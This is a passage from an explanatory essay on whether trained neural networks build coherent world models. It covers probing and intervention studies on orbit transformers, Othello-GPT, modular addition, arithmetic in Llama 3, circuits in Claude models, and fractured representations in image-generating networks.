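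Liu and colleagues ran a linear probe on these lists in the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. The probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on distance.

This probably overstates the damage. The probe tested only the representations entering the first layer, and only for a linear map. The transformer predicted positions very precisely, so later layers must have recovered much of the missing detail. The bins may still have made distances harder to learn.

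In small experiments with points on a sine wave, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, if the number of bins doubles, it takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding data eventually helped less, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot.

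A network can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which gives it the map from the start. But when it generates an orbit, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. With well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, bins could work better when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found them better.

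Even then, Newton's law did not appear in the network's activity until Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the number of past positions the network could use. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse:

| Past positions available | Ellipse, $R^2$ | Force, $R^2$ | Prediction error |
|--|--|--|--|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |
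| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |

### Kepler's method and Newton's

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, decades before Newton explained them by a force. Each account lets us predict a planet's next position.

Newton's way needs only the last two positions. If the planet kept its current velocity, it would move as far in the next step as in the last one, and the force changes this slightly. In the units of these simulations, for a short time step $\Delta t$,

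$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, \frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}.$$

On a circular orbit of radius 1, a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2. Without a force, it would next go to (1.020, 0.199). The force pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

Kepler's way is to fit a curve. With the sun at the origin, every point on the ellipse satisfies

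$$|\mathbf r| = p - e_x x - e_y y,$$

where $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$ are the same all the way round. Three exact positions are enough to find these three numbers, and the network can then continue along the curve without computing a force. If the positions contain errors, using more of them averages the errors out.

The less Newtonian model predicted better because the method based on force has to estimate the planet's velocity from the difference between two noisy positions. With noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the level that worked best in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the error in each component of the velocity is about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.1 / 0.2 \approx 0.7$, while the planet's speed on the circular orbit is 1. Fitting a curve through 100 noisy positions, as Kepler's method does, is far more reliable, so it gave a lower training loss whenever the network had enough context to use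 it.

The summary of *From Kepler to Newton* attributes success to a few simple assumptions rather than more data or larger models. But a context of two positions is the right choice because Newton's law relates each position to the two before it. Someone who didn't know the law and chose the context length by prediction error would have picked the longer one and got a model that had learned Kepler's ellipses. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn to encode the force, but gives little reason to expect it to do so without such guidance.

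### Coherent relative to which model?

The long-context network almost perfectly encoded the few quantities that define an orbit, so it was far from a jumble of rules. It lacked the central quantity of Newton's model, but it looks well organised when judged against Kepler's.

For a single planet orbiting a fixed sun of known mass, the two models even distinguish the same states, because the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine its position and velocity, and vice versa. A network based on either model could therefore treat equivalent histories alike and tell different states apart.

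Newton's and Kepler's methods give different predictions when conditions change. If the sun suddenly lost 5% of its mass, Newton's rule would need only a new value for that mass, while an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would be wrong from that moment on. Adding a second star would be worse for Kepler's method because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but Newton's method could add the second star's force. Liu and colleagues suggest that only a network that has learned the mechanism will work in conditions far from its training data. They didn't test their two networks under such changes.

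To judge whether a network's world model is coherent, we have to specify a model of the world and the range of changes that model should cover. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires someone to specify the model, but the choice isn't arbitrary. Kepler's description is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit, so a network that fits ellipses falls short only if we expect it to handle more than the orbits it learned from. In Othello, a list of the current legal moves isn't enough to predict which moves will be legal next turn, so a network that groups boards by legal moves falls short on the game it was trained to play.

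### What each method can miss

Liu and colleagues read quantities from the activity of a fixed network, whereas Vafa and colleagues observed how a network behaved after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so it is unknown whether the two-position network would learn forces better from a few labels.

Their probes also don't show whether the network uses the force it encodes. When the time step is short, the force is nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions, as the equation above implies. A network that represents two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore comes close to encoding the force, even if it doesn't use the force to make the prediction. Intervening on the encoded force would give stronger evidence of whether the network uses it.

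A probe that decodes the current state can fail to detect that a model predicts changes in that state badly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) gave a planning program the exact state of a simulated cart balancing a pole, then added noise to the program's predictions of how that state would change. The state could still be decoded perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, but the predictions and the program's performance got worse. They call a model faithful only if its representation determines the state and if predicting the next representation gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a probe can be accurate even when structure it does not capture governs what happens off-distribution.

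Failure to transfer is ambiguous too, because fine-tuning changes the network. In Othello, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 10 to 500, while its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853. The scores therefore partly reflect the fine-tuning procedure. A network can also do poorly on this test while encoding the state well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on another Othello transformer classified squares as mine, theirs or empty with about 98.6% accuracy.

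Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later used both methods in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, on orbit transformers of about the same size as the original, with the same 7,000 bins and long context. After fine-tuning on 25 correct forces per orbit, they measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means a right angle on average. The plain transformer scored 0.337. One that had also learned to predict forces during pre-training scored 0.280, so even direct training on forces didn't improve transfer.

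The networks may never have learned forces that held for the test orbits, so that result does not prove that the transfer test misses knowledge a network has. The test orbits had much heavier stars than those in training, and on one of them, the force output of closely related networks did no better than an arrow with a fixed direction.

Christou and colleagues did improve the score by combining two changes. They had the network predict each planet's movement relative to its star, and also trained it to predict how its own representation of a body would change from one observation to the next, much as in next-latent prediction. The score rose to 0.544, compared with 0.373 for relative positions alone, though both figures come from a single pre-training run. But when they trained linear probes to read acceleration from the two networks without fine-tuning them, the probes failed almost completely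 on both, with errors about 99% as large as those from always answering zero. Fine-tuning had revealed a difference between the networks that the linear probes did not detect.

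## What is found inside trained networks

Whether a network encodes a state is a separate question from how it computes and uses that state. Researchers have studied both questions most thoroughly in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on lists of moves such as E3, D3, C5. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill (the four central squares are full from the start). The input doesn't include the board, the rules or which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Vafa and colleagues later tested the behaviour of both networks.

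The synthetic-game network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. Some test boards may still have been familiar, since different move orders can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves as input, so it could benefit from this only by treating different move sequences as leading to the same position.

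The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would have an error rate of about 47%. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Random weights | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|--|--|--|--|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (a small network) | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

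Only the nonlinear probes worked well. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that these results did not convince her at first, because a powerful probe can do the computation itself. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the extreme case, in which the probe recovers the list of moves from the network's activity and computes the board from scratch. The results for a network with random weights are evidence against this, because such a network also preserves some information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe could do little with it. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that a probe can use more easily, so the control doesn't rule out that the probe computes the board.

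The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues ran the network on an unfinished game and used gradient descent to adjust the network's activations, not its parameters, until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. If the network uses the encoded board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

For an altered board with eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared those moves with the network's top eight predictions and counted both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6% of the altered boards can have produced any error. On boards that no legal game could reach, where the network can't have learned which moves tend to follow, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

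Li and colleagues had to edit several layers. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The later layers were evidently still computing the colour from the moves, so no single layer determines the network's final representation of the board.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes do work if they instead classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), which is how the network encodes the discs.

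Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when $m \times t$ is 1. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ separates the black discs from the white ones, for the same reason that no weighted sum of button presses gives the state of the light switch. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even if both numbers are plainly present in the network's activations.

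Linear probes that classified squares as "black", "white" or "empty" were right for about 75% of squares. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would do about as well. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right for up to 99.6% of squares. Errors become more common towards the end of the game, but if errors on different squares were independent, 99.6% accuracy would mean that about 77% of boards were correct on all 64 squares.

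Nanda and colleagues also simplified the intervention. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a fixed list of numbers, the "mine" direction, to the activity at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A linear probe isn't powerful enough to compute the board from a list of moves, so these results answer Mitchell's objection. Mitchell reports that she and her collaborators tried to disprove the results and failed.

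In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also found a linear encoding of the two players' pieces. This encoding affects the network's choices, though how strongly depends on the layer and the network's size. Yuan and Søgaard extended the Othello test to seven language models in 2025. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the models had different architectures but converged on very similar representations of the board.

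Part of the board's geometry seems to be present too. When Beckmann and Queloz projected the directions for all the squares onto a plane, the rows and columns formed a grid. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues saw a jumbled version of the grid even with an untrained network, and nobody has shown that the trained network uses this arrangement.

### One local rule, step by step

Being able to read the board from the network's activations doesn't explain how the network computes it from the moves. The method for identifying empty squares is simple, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the move sequence, pass on which moves have occurred. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before the first layer's heads and 98.9% of the time after them. The network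 uses much the same method for all 60 playable squares.

Disc colours are harder to compute, because one move can flip discs in several directions. Student researchers supervised by Nanda reported in a mid-2024 blog post that Othello-GPT seems to compute colours with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They couldn't rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm.

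A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of these rules. In its notation, letters label the rows and numbers the columns, so A4 is on the top edge and B4, C4 and D4 are directly below it. The rule is that if a player has just played at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is a sensible guess because every move must capture at least one disc, and a move at A4 often captures discs in the column below.

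The network carries out the rule in its first two layers:

1. When A4 is played, a neuron in the first layer becomes active.
2. Its activity helps to activate a neuron in the second layer, whose output pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the opponent of the player now to move has just played.
3. If nobody has played at B4 yet, a different first-layer neuron becomes active and suppresses the second-layer neuron. Three attention heads supply the information about B4.

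The author checked the rule on 50 games. The second-layer neuron was inactive only in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty when A4 was played. In the other 44, the rule was right about both squares 37 times (84%). In the remaining seven, at least one square should have been "mine", so the rule shifted the encoding in the wrong direction, but later layers corrected all seven mistakes. In one of these games, the probe's output for both squares went from "yours" to undecided to "mine" over three consecutive layers.

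The rule accounts for a modest share of any one decision. In the game where the author first noticed it, the second-layer neuron supplied about 37% of the change in the encoding of C4 between the two layers. The move at A4 accounted for about 60% of that neuron's activity, and so for about 22% of the change. Two other neurons pushed squares in the same column in the same direction. The note is good evidence for one rule, but it doesn't establish whether the rest of the board works this way.

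The students also studied the second step, from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if a straight line runs from the empty square over one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. They listed 1,036 such patterns and found neurons that respond to particular groups of them. In three of the later layers, neurons that were each tied to a single move detected 75% of the patterns almost perfectly. When the students switched off pattern neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the matching move fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and the probabilities of other moves barely changed. Pattern neurons in the last layer instead lowered the matching move's probability, perhaps because the network has to spread its probability evenly over all the legal moves.

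### Is there a better method for eight layers?

A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't make that many updates one after another in a single pass, and it can't spread them over the moves either. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a layer can use only what was computed at earlier positions by the same depth. The finished board after move 29 exists only in the later layers, so the early layers at move 30 can use only partly computed versions of it.

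Combining inputs in pairs, which works for the light switch, would in principle take only six rounds for 60 moves. But each combined step would have to specify what a run of moves does to every possible board, and there are far too many boards for that. Some readers of the students' post therefore replied that a large set of local rules that correct one another may be close to the best a network of this shape can do.

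Others objected to the contrast between rules and algorithms. A computer chip can add two binary numbers without working through the digits in order. For each position, it checks whether some lower position has two 1s and every position in between has at least one 1. If so, it carries a 1 into that position. When adding 011 and 001, for example, the rightmost position has two 1s and the middle one has a single 1, so a 1 is carried into the leftmost position and the sum is 100. Someone who looked only at the chip would see many small checks, even though together they perform addition exactly.

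The 1,036 patterns similarly all follow from the one-sentence definition of a legal move, although they look like a long list of special cases. Of these, 336 run along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals. A network that detects every pattern has the rule, even though it stores the rule in pieces.

The A4 rule is different because it is only an approximation, and the network needs other rules to correct it. So the reply about the chip applies better to the step from the board to the legal moves than to the step from the moves to the board.

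Nanda and colleagues also found signs of a more systematic process in the network. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which suits an encoding in terms of "mine" and "yours". The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the predictions changed to mostly match the board on which that disc had not flipped, with average errors down from 1.69 to 0.49. Because flipped discs are what changes between one board and the next, this looks like part of a general procedure for updating the board, although the network has too few layers to repeat such a procedure for every move.

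The network doesn't always rely on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. A cruder test may be enough when few squares are empty, because most of them are legal moves. The board representation still matters late in the game, since intervening on it after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits work in parallel, or that early layers make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

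### Two ways to add

The comparison is cleaner in arithmetic, because the general rule is known in advance. The best example of a compact rule comes from the small network that learned addition modulo 113 by rotating around a circle. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out how the network does this.

The network first converts each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then combines the angles of the two inputs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with a rule from trigonometry:

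$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

A matching rule gives the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

A single circle is too imprecise. With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2. Other wrong answers score well on some circles but badly on others.

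The evidence that the network works this way is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and it predicts new sums better than the network does. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the rule developed. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights. The network first memorised the training pairs. The circles then formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The sudden rise in accuracy, which researchers call grokking, came only in a third phase, when the penalty removed the memorised answers. Without the penalty or a similar constraint, the network didn't grok. So in this case a general rule replaced an earlier solution that already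 fitted the training data, but only when training included a constraint beyond the prediction loss.

Language models add differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components matter, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and later layers then produce the answer. In each of these layers, 200 neurons, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

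Many of these neurons follow patterns that a person can recognise. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of answers from 130 to 160, and a third raises the scores of answers ending in 8. No single neuron determines the result, but 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple pattern of this kind. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, so the model doesn't use a single mechanism for all arithmetic.

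"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. The test for matching neurons to heuristics was fairly lenient, since a neuron counted if its strongest responses overlapped with a heuristic's pattern by more than 60%. The researchers located the arithmetic circuit using only problems that the model got right, so the circuit explains correct answers better than mistakes.

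The two mechanisms are similar in some ways. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 repeats its response every ten numbers, like a point going round a circle of ten. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies which suggest that large models also combine such repeating patterns in ordinary addition. Both mechanisms also get an answer by adding up scores that are individually ambiguous. The important difference is that each of the modular network's five circles applies to every pair of numbers, while many of the neurons in Llama 3 cover only part of the range, so Llama 3 could be accurate in one region and wrong in another.

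### Why the two networks learned different methods

| | Modular addition | Ordinary sums in language models |
|--|--|--|
| Training data | 3,831 pairs, repeated thousands of times | sums scattered through general text |
| Other tasks to learn | none | everything else in the text |
| Can the network memorise the training examples? | yes, and it does so early | only a small share |
| When the final method appears | after about 10,000 passes | early in training, then refined |

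Each heuristic in the language model lowers the loss as soon as it appears. If a model gives equal probability to 1,000 possible answers, its loss is about 6.9. A rule that narrows the answer to the numbers from 150 to 180 cuts the loss to about 3.4, and a rule about last digits cuts it further. Training can therefore add heuristics one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics already explained most of the models' behaviour early in training, and they saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an older method.

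The modular network had fitted all its training pairs long before it generalised, so better predictions on those pairs could hardly lower its loss any further. The weight penalty still favoured a solution that fitted every pair with smaller weights. Similarly, in the example of the towns on the road, one map takes less memory than a long list of distances if the questions cover enough pairs of towns.

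However, the two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Training settings and the type of network also affect what a network learns, along with the data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing only the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different methods for the same modular task. Simple networks without attention used a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, while transformers used far fewer.

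The same review mentions a proof that the circular solution has the largest possible margin. The preference for large margins therefore favours the general rule here, whereas in the cow and camel example it favoured the background over the animal's shape. One reason may be that no single input in modular addition helps predict the answer the way grass helps predict a cow. If the second number can be anything, knowing the first leaves all 113 answers equally likely.

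*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circular features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism. In mechanisms of this kind, some components start with random values that happen to suit the task, and training amplifies them.

### Place, time and circuits in larger models

Othello-GPT can devote all its capacity to the board of one game, while a general language model has to share its capacity among many subjects. The best-known evidence that general models encode something like a map comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes on Llama 2. Beckmann and Queloz report that the two found directions in the model's activations for latitude and longitude, and others for historical periods.

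Word counts contain some geographic information (see the discussion of definitions), and the same may be true of dates, since people and events from one period tend to appear in the same texts. So reading coordinates from a model's activity doesn't establish much unless the model also uses them. For Othello, researchers could move a disc in the model's activity and check the result against the rules. The equivalent test would be to move a city and see whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring towns and time zones all change to match.

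Beckmann and Queloz suggest how a model might use an encoded date. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, so in a text about 1900 the feature for that year could suppress the usual link between the bridge and San Francisco. They know of no experiment that has tested this.

Interventions on single concepts in large models have strong effects. Researchers at Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The feature reached its highest values only when the input concerned that bridge, not bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. But this is a poor test of coherence, because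 ordinary text never produces such an extreme value.

Critics question how reliably sparse autoencoders recover the features a model actually uses. Some recovered features don't hold up on new data. The autoencoders can also split one concept across several features or merge two concepts into one feature.

Some mechanisms in language models are general rules rather than associations between particular things. An induction head helps a model continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Michael" was followed by "Jordan" earlier, the model predicts "Jordan" after the next "Michael". This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first marks "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, the second finds the word with that mark and raises the probability that it comes next. The mechanism works equally well for random strings, so it doesn't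 depend on a learned association between "Michael" and "Jordan".

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic began to extract circuits for individual prompts from Claude 3.5 models, including circuits for medical diagnosis and for planning a poem. Networks trained to predict the next token never learned to plan the first step in the path-star task, but the poem circuit is evidence that such training doesn't always prevent planning.

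A more mundane case, counting the characters in a line, is the clearest example of a tracked state in these models. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to keep this count itself, because the tokens don't include it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count and the line's width geometrically and rotates one relative to the other to detect that the end is near. This is much closer to the circles of modular addition than to a list of memorised cases.

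These results show what production models can contain, but not how much of their behaviour works this way. They also concern models well behind the best of late 2026. A circuit found for one prompt may not be the one the model uses for a similar prompt, and judging coherence requires knowing whether the model uses the same circuit for both.

### When heuristics compute a state

Mitchell compares Othello-GPT's local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of planets. The epicycles gave mostly accurate predictions but were neither economical nor abstract. She doubts, for instance, that the network's rules would work on a ten-by-ten board. The network as built could not accept such a game, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would add those tokens and measure how much more training the network needs.

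Her comparison is about how the network computes the board, while the probes and interventions test what it computes and whether it uses the result. A network can have a model even if it computes that model from approximations. A navigator, for example, may estimate a ship's position from several bearings, none of them reliable alone, and then use that estimate to plot a course, avoid rocks and predict the time of arrival.

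Othello-GPT uses many local rules to compute one encoded board, and its predicted moves depend on that board. It therefore has both a bag of heuristics and a world model, in the sense of an encoded state that it uses. In Llama 3, by contrast, most of the arithmetic neurons act on the scores of the answers without producing a shared intermediate state. Othello-GPT may use both kinds of computation at once late in a game. Interventions can help tell the two apart, because editing an encoded state has little effect on rules that bypass it.

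How the network computes the board still matters for coherence, because local rules can produce errors that depend on the order of moves. Suppose two games reach the same board, but A4 was the last move in one and an early move in the other. The rule about A4 acts on the final position only in the first game. If it shifts the encoding of B4 toward the wrong value and no later rule corrects it, the network will encode two different boards for one state. Corrections succeeded in all seven cases checked, and the synthetic-game network's near-perfect compression score suggests that they usually do. A network trained on narrower data may have rules that correct one another only in games like those in its training data. That would fit the championship network's illegal moves after random detours, though nobody seems to have traced those errors to particular rules.

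The interventions on unreachable boards don't rule out such failures, because they insert a board directly and test only whether the network can compute the legal moves on it. They skip the step where the network uses approximate rules to compute the board from a sequence of moves, so they don't test whether it gets the right board when the sequence is unusual.

Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because they lack the memory and speed to use huge numbers of specific rules, and that machines might need similar constraints. The modular network slightly supports her view, since it generalised only under a penalty on its weights. The students proposed training Othello networks of different sizes to see whether the smaller ones, with less room for separate rules, learn a more compact method.

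## Whether good performance brings well-organised representations

Othello-GPT computes its answers with many local rules, while the modular addition network uses one general rule. Researchers disagree about which approach is more typical of capable networks.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for the same concept, such as separate ones for counting bricks and counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, such as when the kind of object changes the count. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and no interference between concepts.

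*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues more optimistically that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

### One picture, two networks

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden unit also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can see everything the unit does by displaying those numbers as a picture. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

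Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software then made the next generation by combining and slightly altering the networks that generated the chosen pictures. The networks started small, and the software occasionally added units and connections. Visitors had no set goal and could continue from pictures that other people had published.

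One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generates it into a standard layered form that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

In the evolved network's hidden units, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the left and right sides don't match until the output layer.

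The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole picture. In a similar pair of networks that draw an apple, one weight in the evolved network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

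A much smaller example shows how identical outputs can respond differently to a change of weight. Suppose a pixel's brightness should equal its distance from the vertical axis, $|x|$. One network computes that distance once, and another treats the two halves of the picture separately:

$$\text{unified: } w\,|x| \qquad\qquad \text{fractured: } a\max(x,0) + b\max(-x,0)$$

If all three weights are 1, both networks give 0.4 at $x = 0.4$ and at $x = -0.4$. Raising $w$ to 1.5 gives 0.6 on both sides. Raising $a$ to 1.5 gives 0.6 on the right but leaves 0.4 on the left.

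Learning also works by changing weights, so Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to make further learning harder. If a model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned in one won't carry over to the other.

### How much the pictures prove

The trained skull network might be orderly in a way that single units don't show, because a network can encode a property in a combination of units. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew each layer using its principal components, the combinations that account for most of the variation. The layers looked only slightly more organised. Changing the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't examine units one at a time, still distorted the trained network's skull but mostly preserved the symmetry of the evolved network's. Networks with ordinary ReLU units were irregular too.

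The comparison also favours Picbreeder because its visitors chose among altered copies of networks, so a network had more descendants if small changes to it produced appealing pictures. Varying the weights therefore tests a property that visitors indirectly selected for and gradient descent never rewarded. The experiment shows that a network can produce a perfect output without being well organised, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent is unusually bad at producing well-organised networks.

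It also doesn't show a shortcut failing. The training set contained every pixel of the picture, and the network gets them all right. The drawback appears only when someone changes the weights.

Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always causes fracture. They note that in earlier work, networks that were evolved to match a fixed target picture had more units and connections than the Picbreeder originals, so a fixed goal may matter more than the search method. They trained each network on only one picture, and say that training on many skulls might produce either a unified representation or more fragments. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions in this setting, but only in a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

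The evidence from language models is thinner. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have learned either a single way to count or several that now all give the right answer. They also cite findings that Othello-GPT uses local rules and that language models use heuristics for arithmetic, but those findings come from small or older models.

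### Training a network to be regular

Two of the same researchers contributed to a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which added a second network called a unified factored organiser, or UFO. The UFO is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Its input is the main network's activity, and its narrow layer has only two to four units.

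The main network trains on its ordinary loss plus the autoencoder's reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat r_k - r_k\|^2$$

Each $r_k$ is a list of $n$ activity values, such as one unit's activity on $n$ inputs, and $\hat r_k$ is its reconstruction. The weight $\lambda(t)$ starts at zero so that the main network can begin learning its task first. The researchers rescale the activity before reconstruction, so the main network has to lower the penalty by making its activity easier to compress rather than smaller.

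The autoencoder trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best. If it also learned to reconstruct irregular activity, training would put less pressure on the main network to become regular.

In networks trained to draw a butterfly, the penalty produced more symmetric hidden units. The results varied with the random seed, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly worse. In one version, many units were regular but redundant. Redundancy is a sign of fracture, so activity that is easy to compress isn't necessarily unified.

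The numerical results come from division modulo 97. The researchers trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded when it reached 99% accuracy on the other half. The table gives the median number of training steps this took over eight runs, all with a penalty on large weights. The autoencoder compressed attention weights, which determine how much the transformer draws on each earlier token. It received either all of a layer's attention weights for one problem or the weights of a single attention connection across problems.

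| Autoencoder | One problem at a time | One connection across problems |
|--|--|--|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Random and never trained | 33,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| Trained on all activity | 41,000 | 38,000 |
| Trained on the most regular activity | 13,000 | 8,000 |

The best version was about 12 times faster than the weight penalty alone. Without the weight penalty, it reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of 114, although two of the eight runs never generalised.

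In one version, the network generalised three times faster with an untrained autoencoder than with none, so some of the benefit must come from the narrow layer itself rather than from a learned model of good organisation. The figures also leave out the autoencoder's extra computation. Still, the results are good evidence that a penalty on irregular activity can make a network generalise much sooner, at least on a task with a compact general rule. Sheppard and colleagues haven't tried the method on large language models, and their current version relies on inputs of a fixed length.

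### How to measure whether models agree

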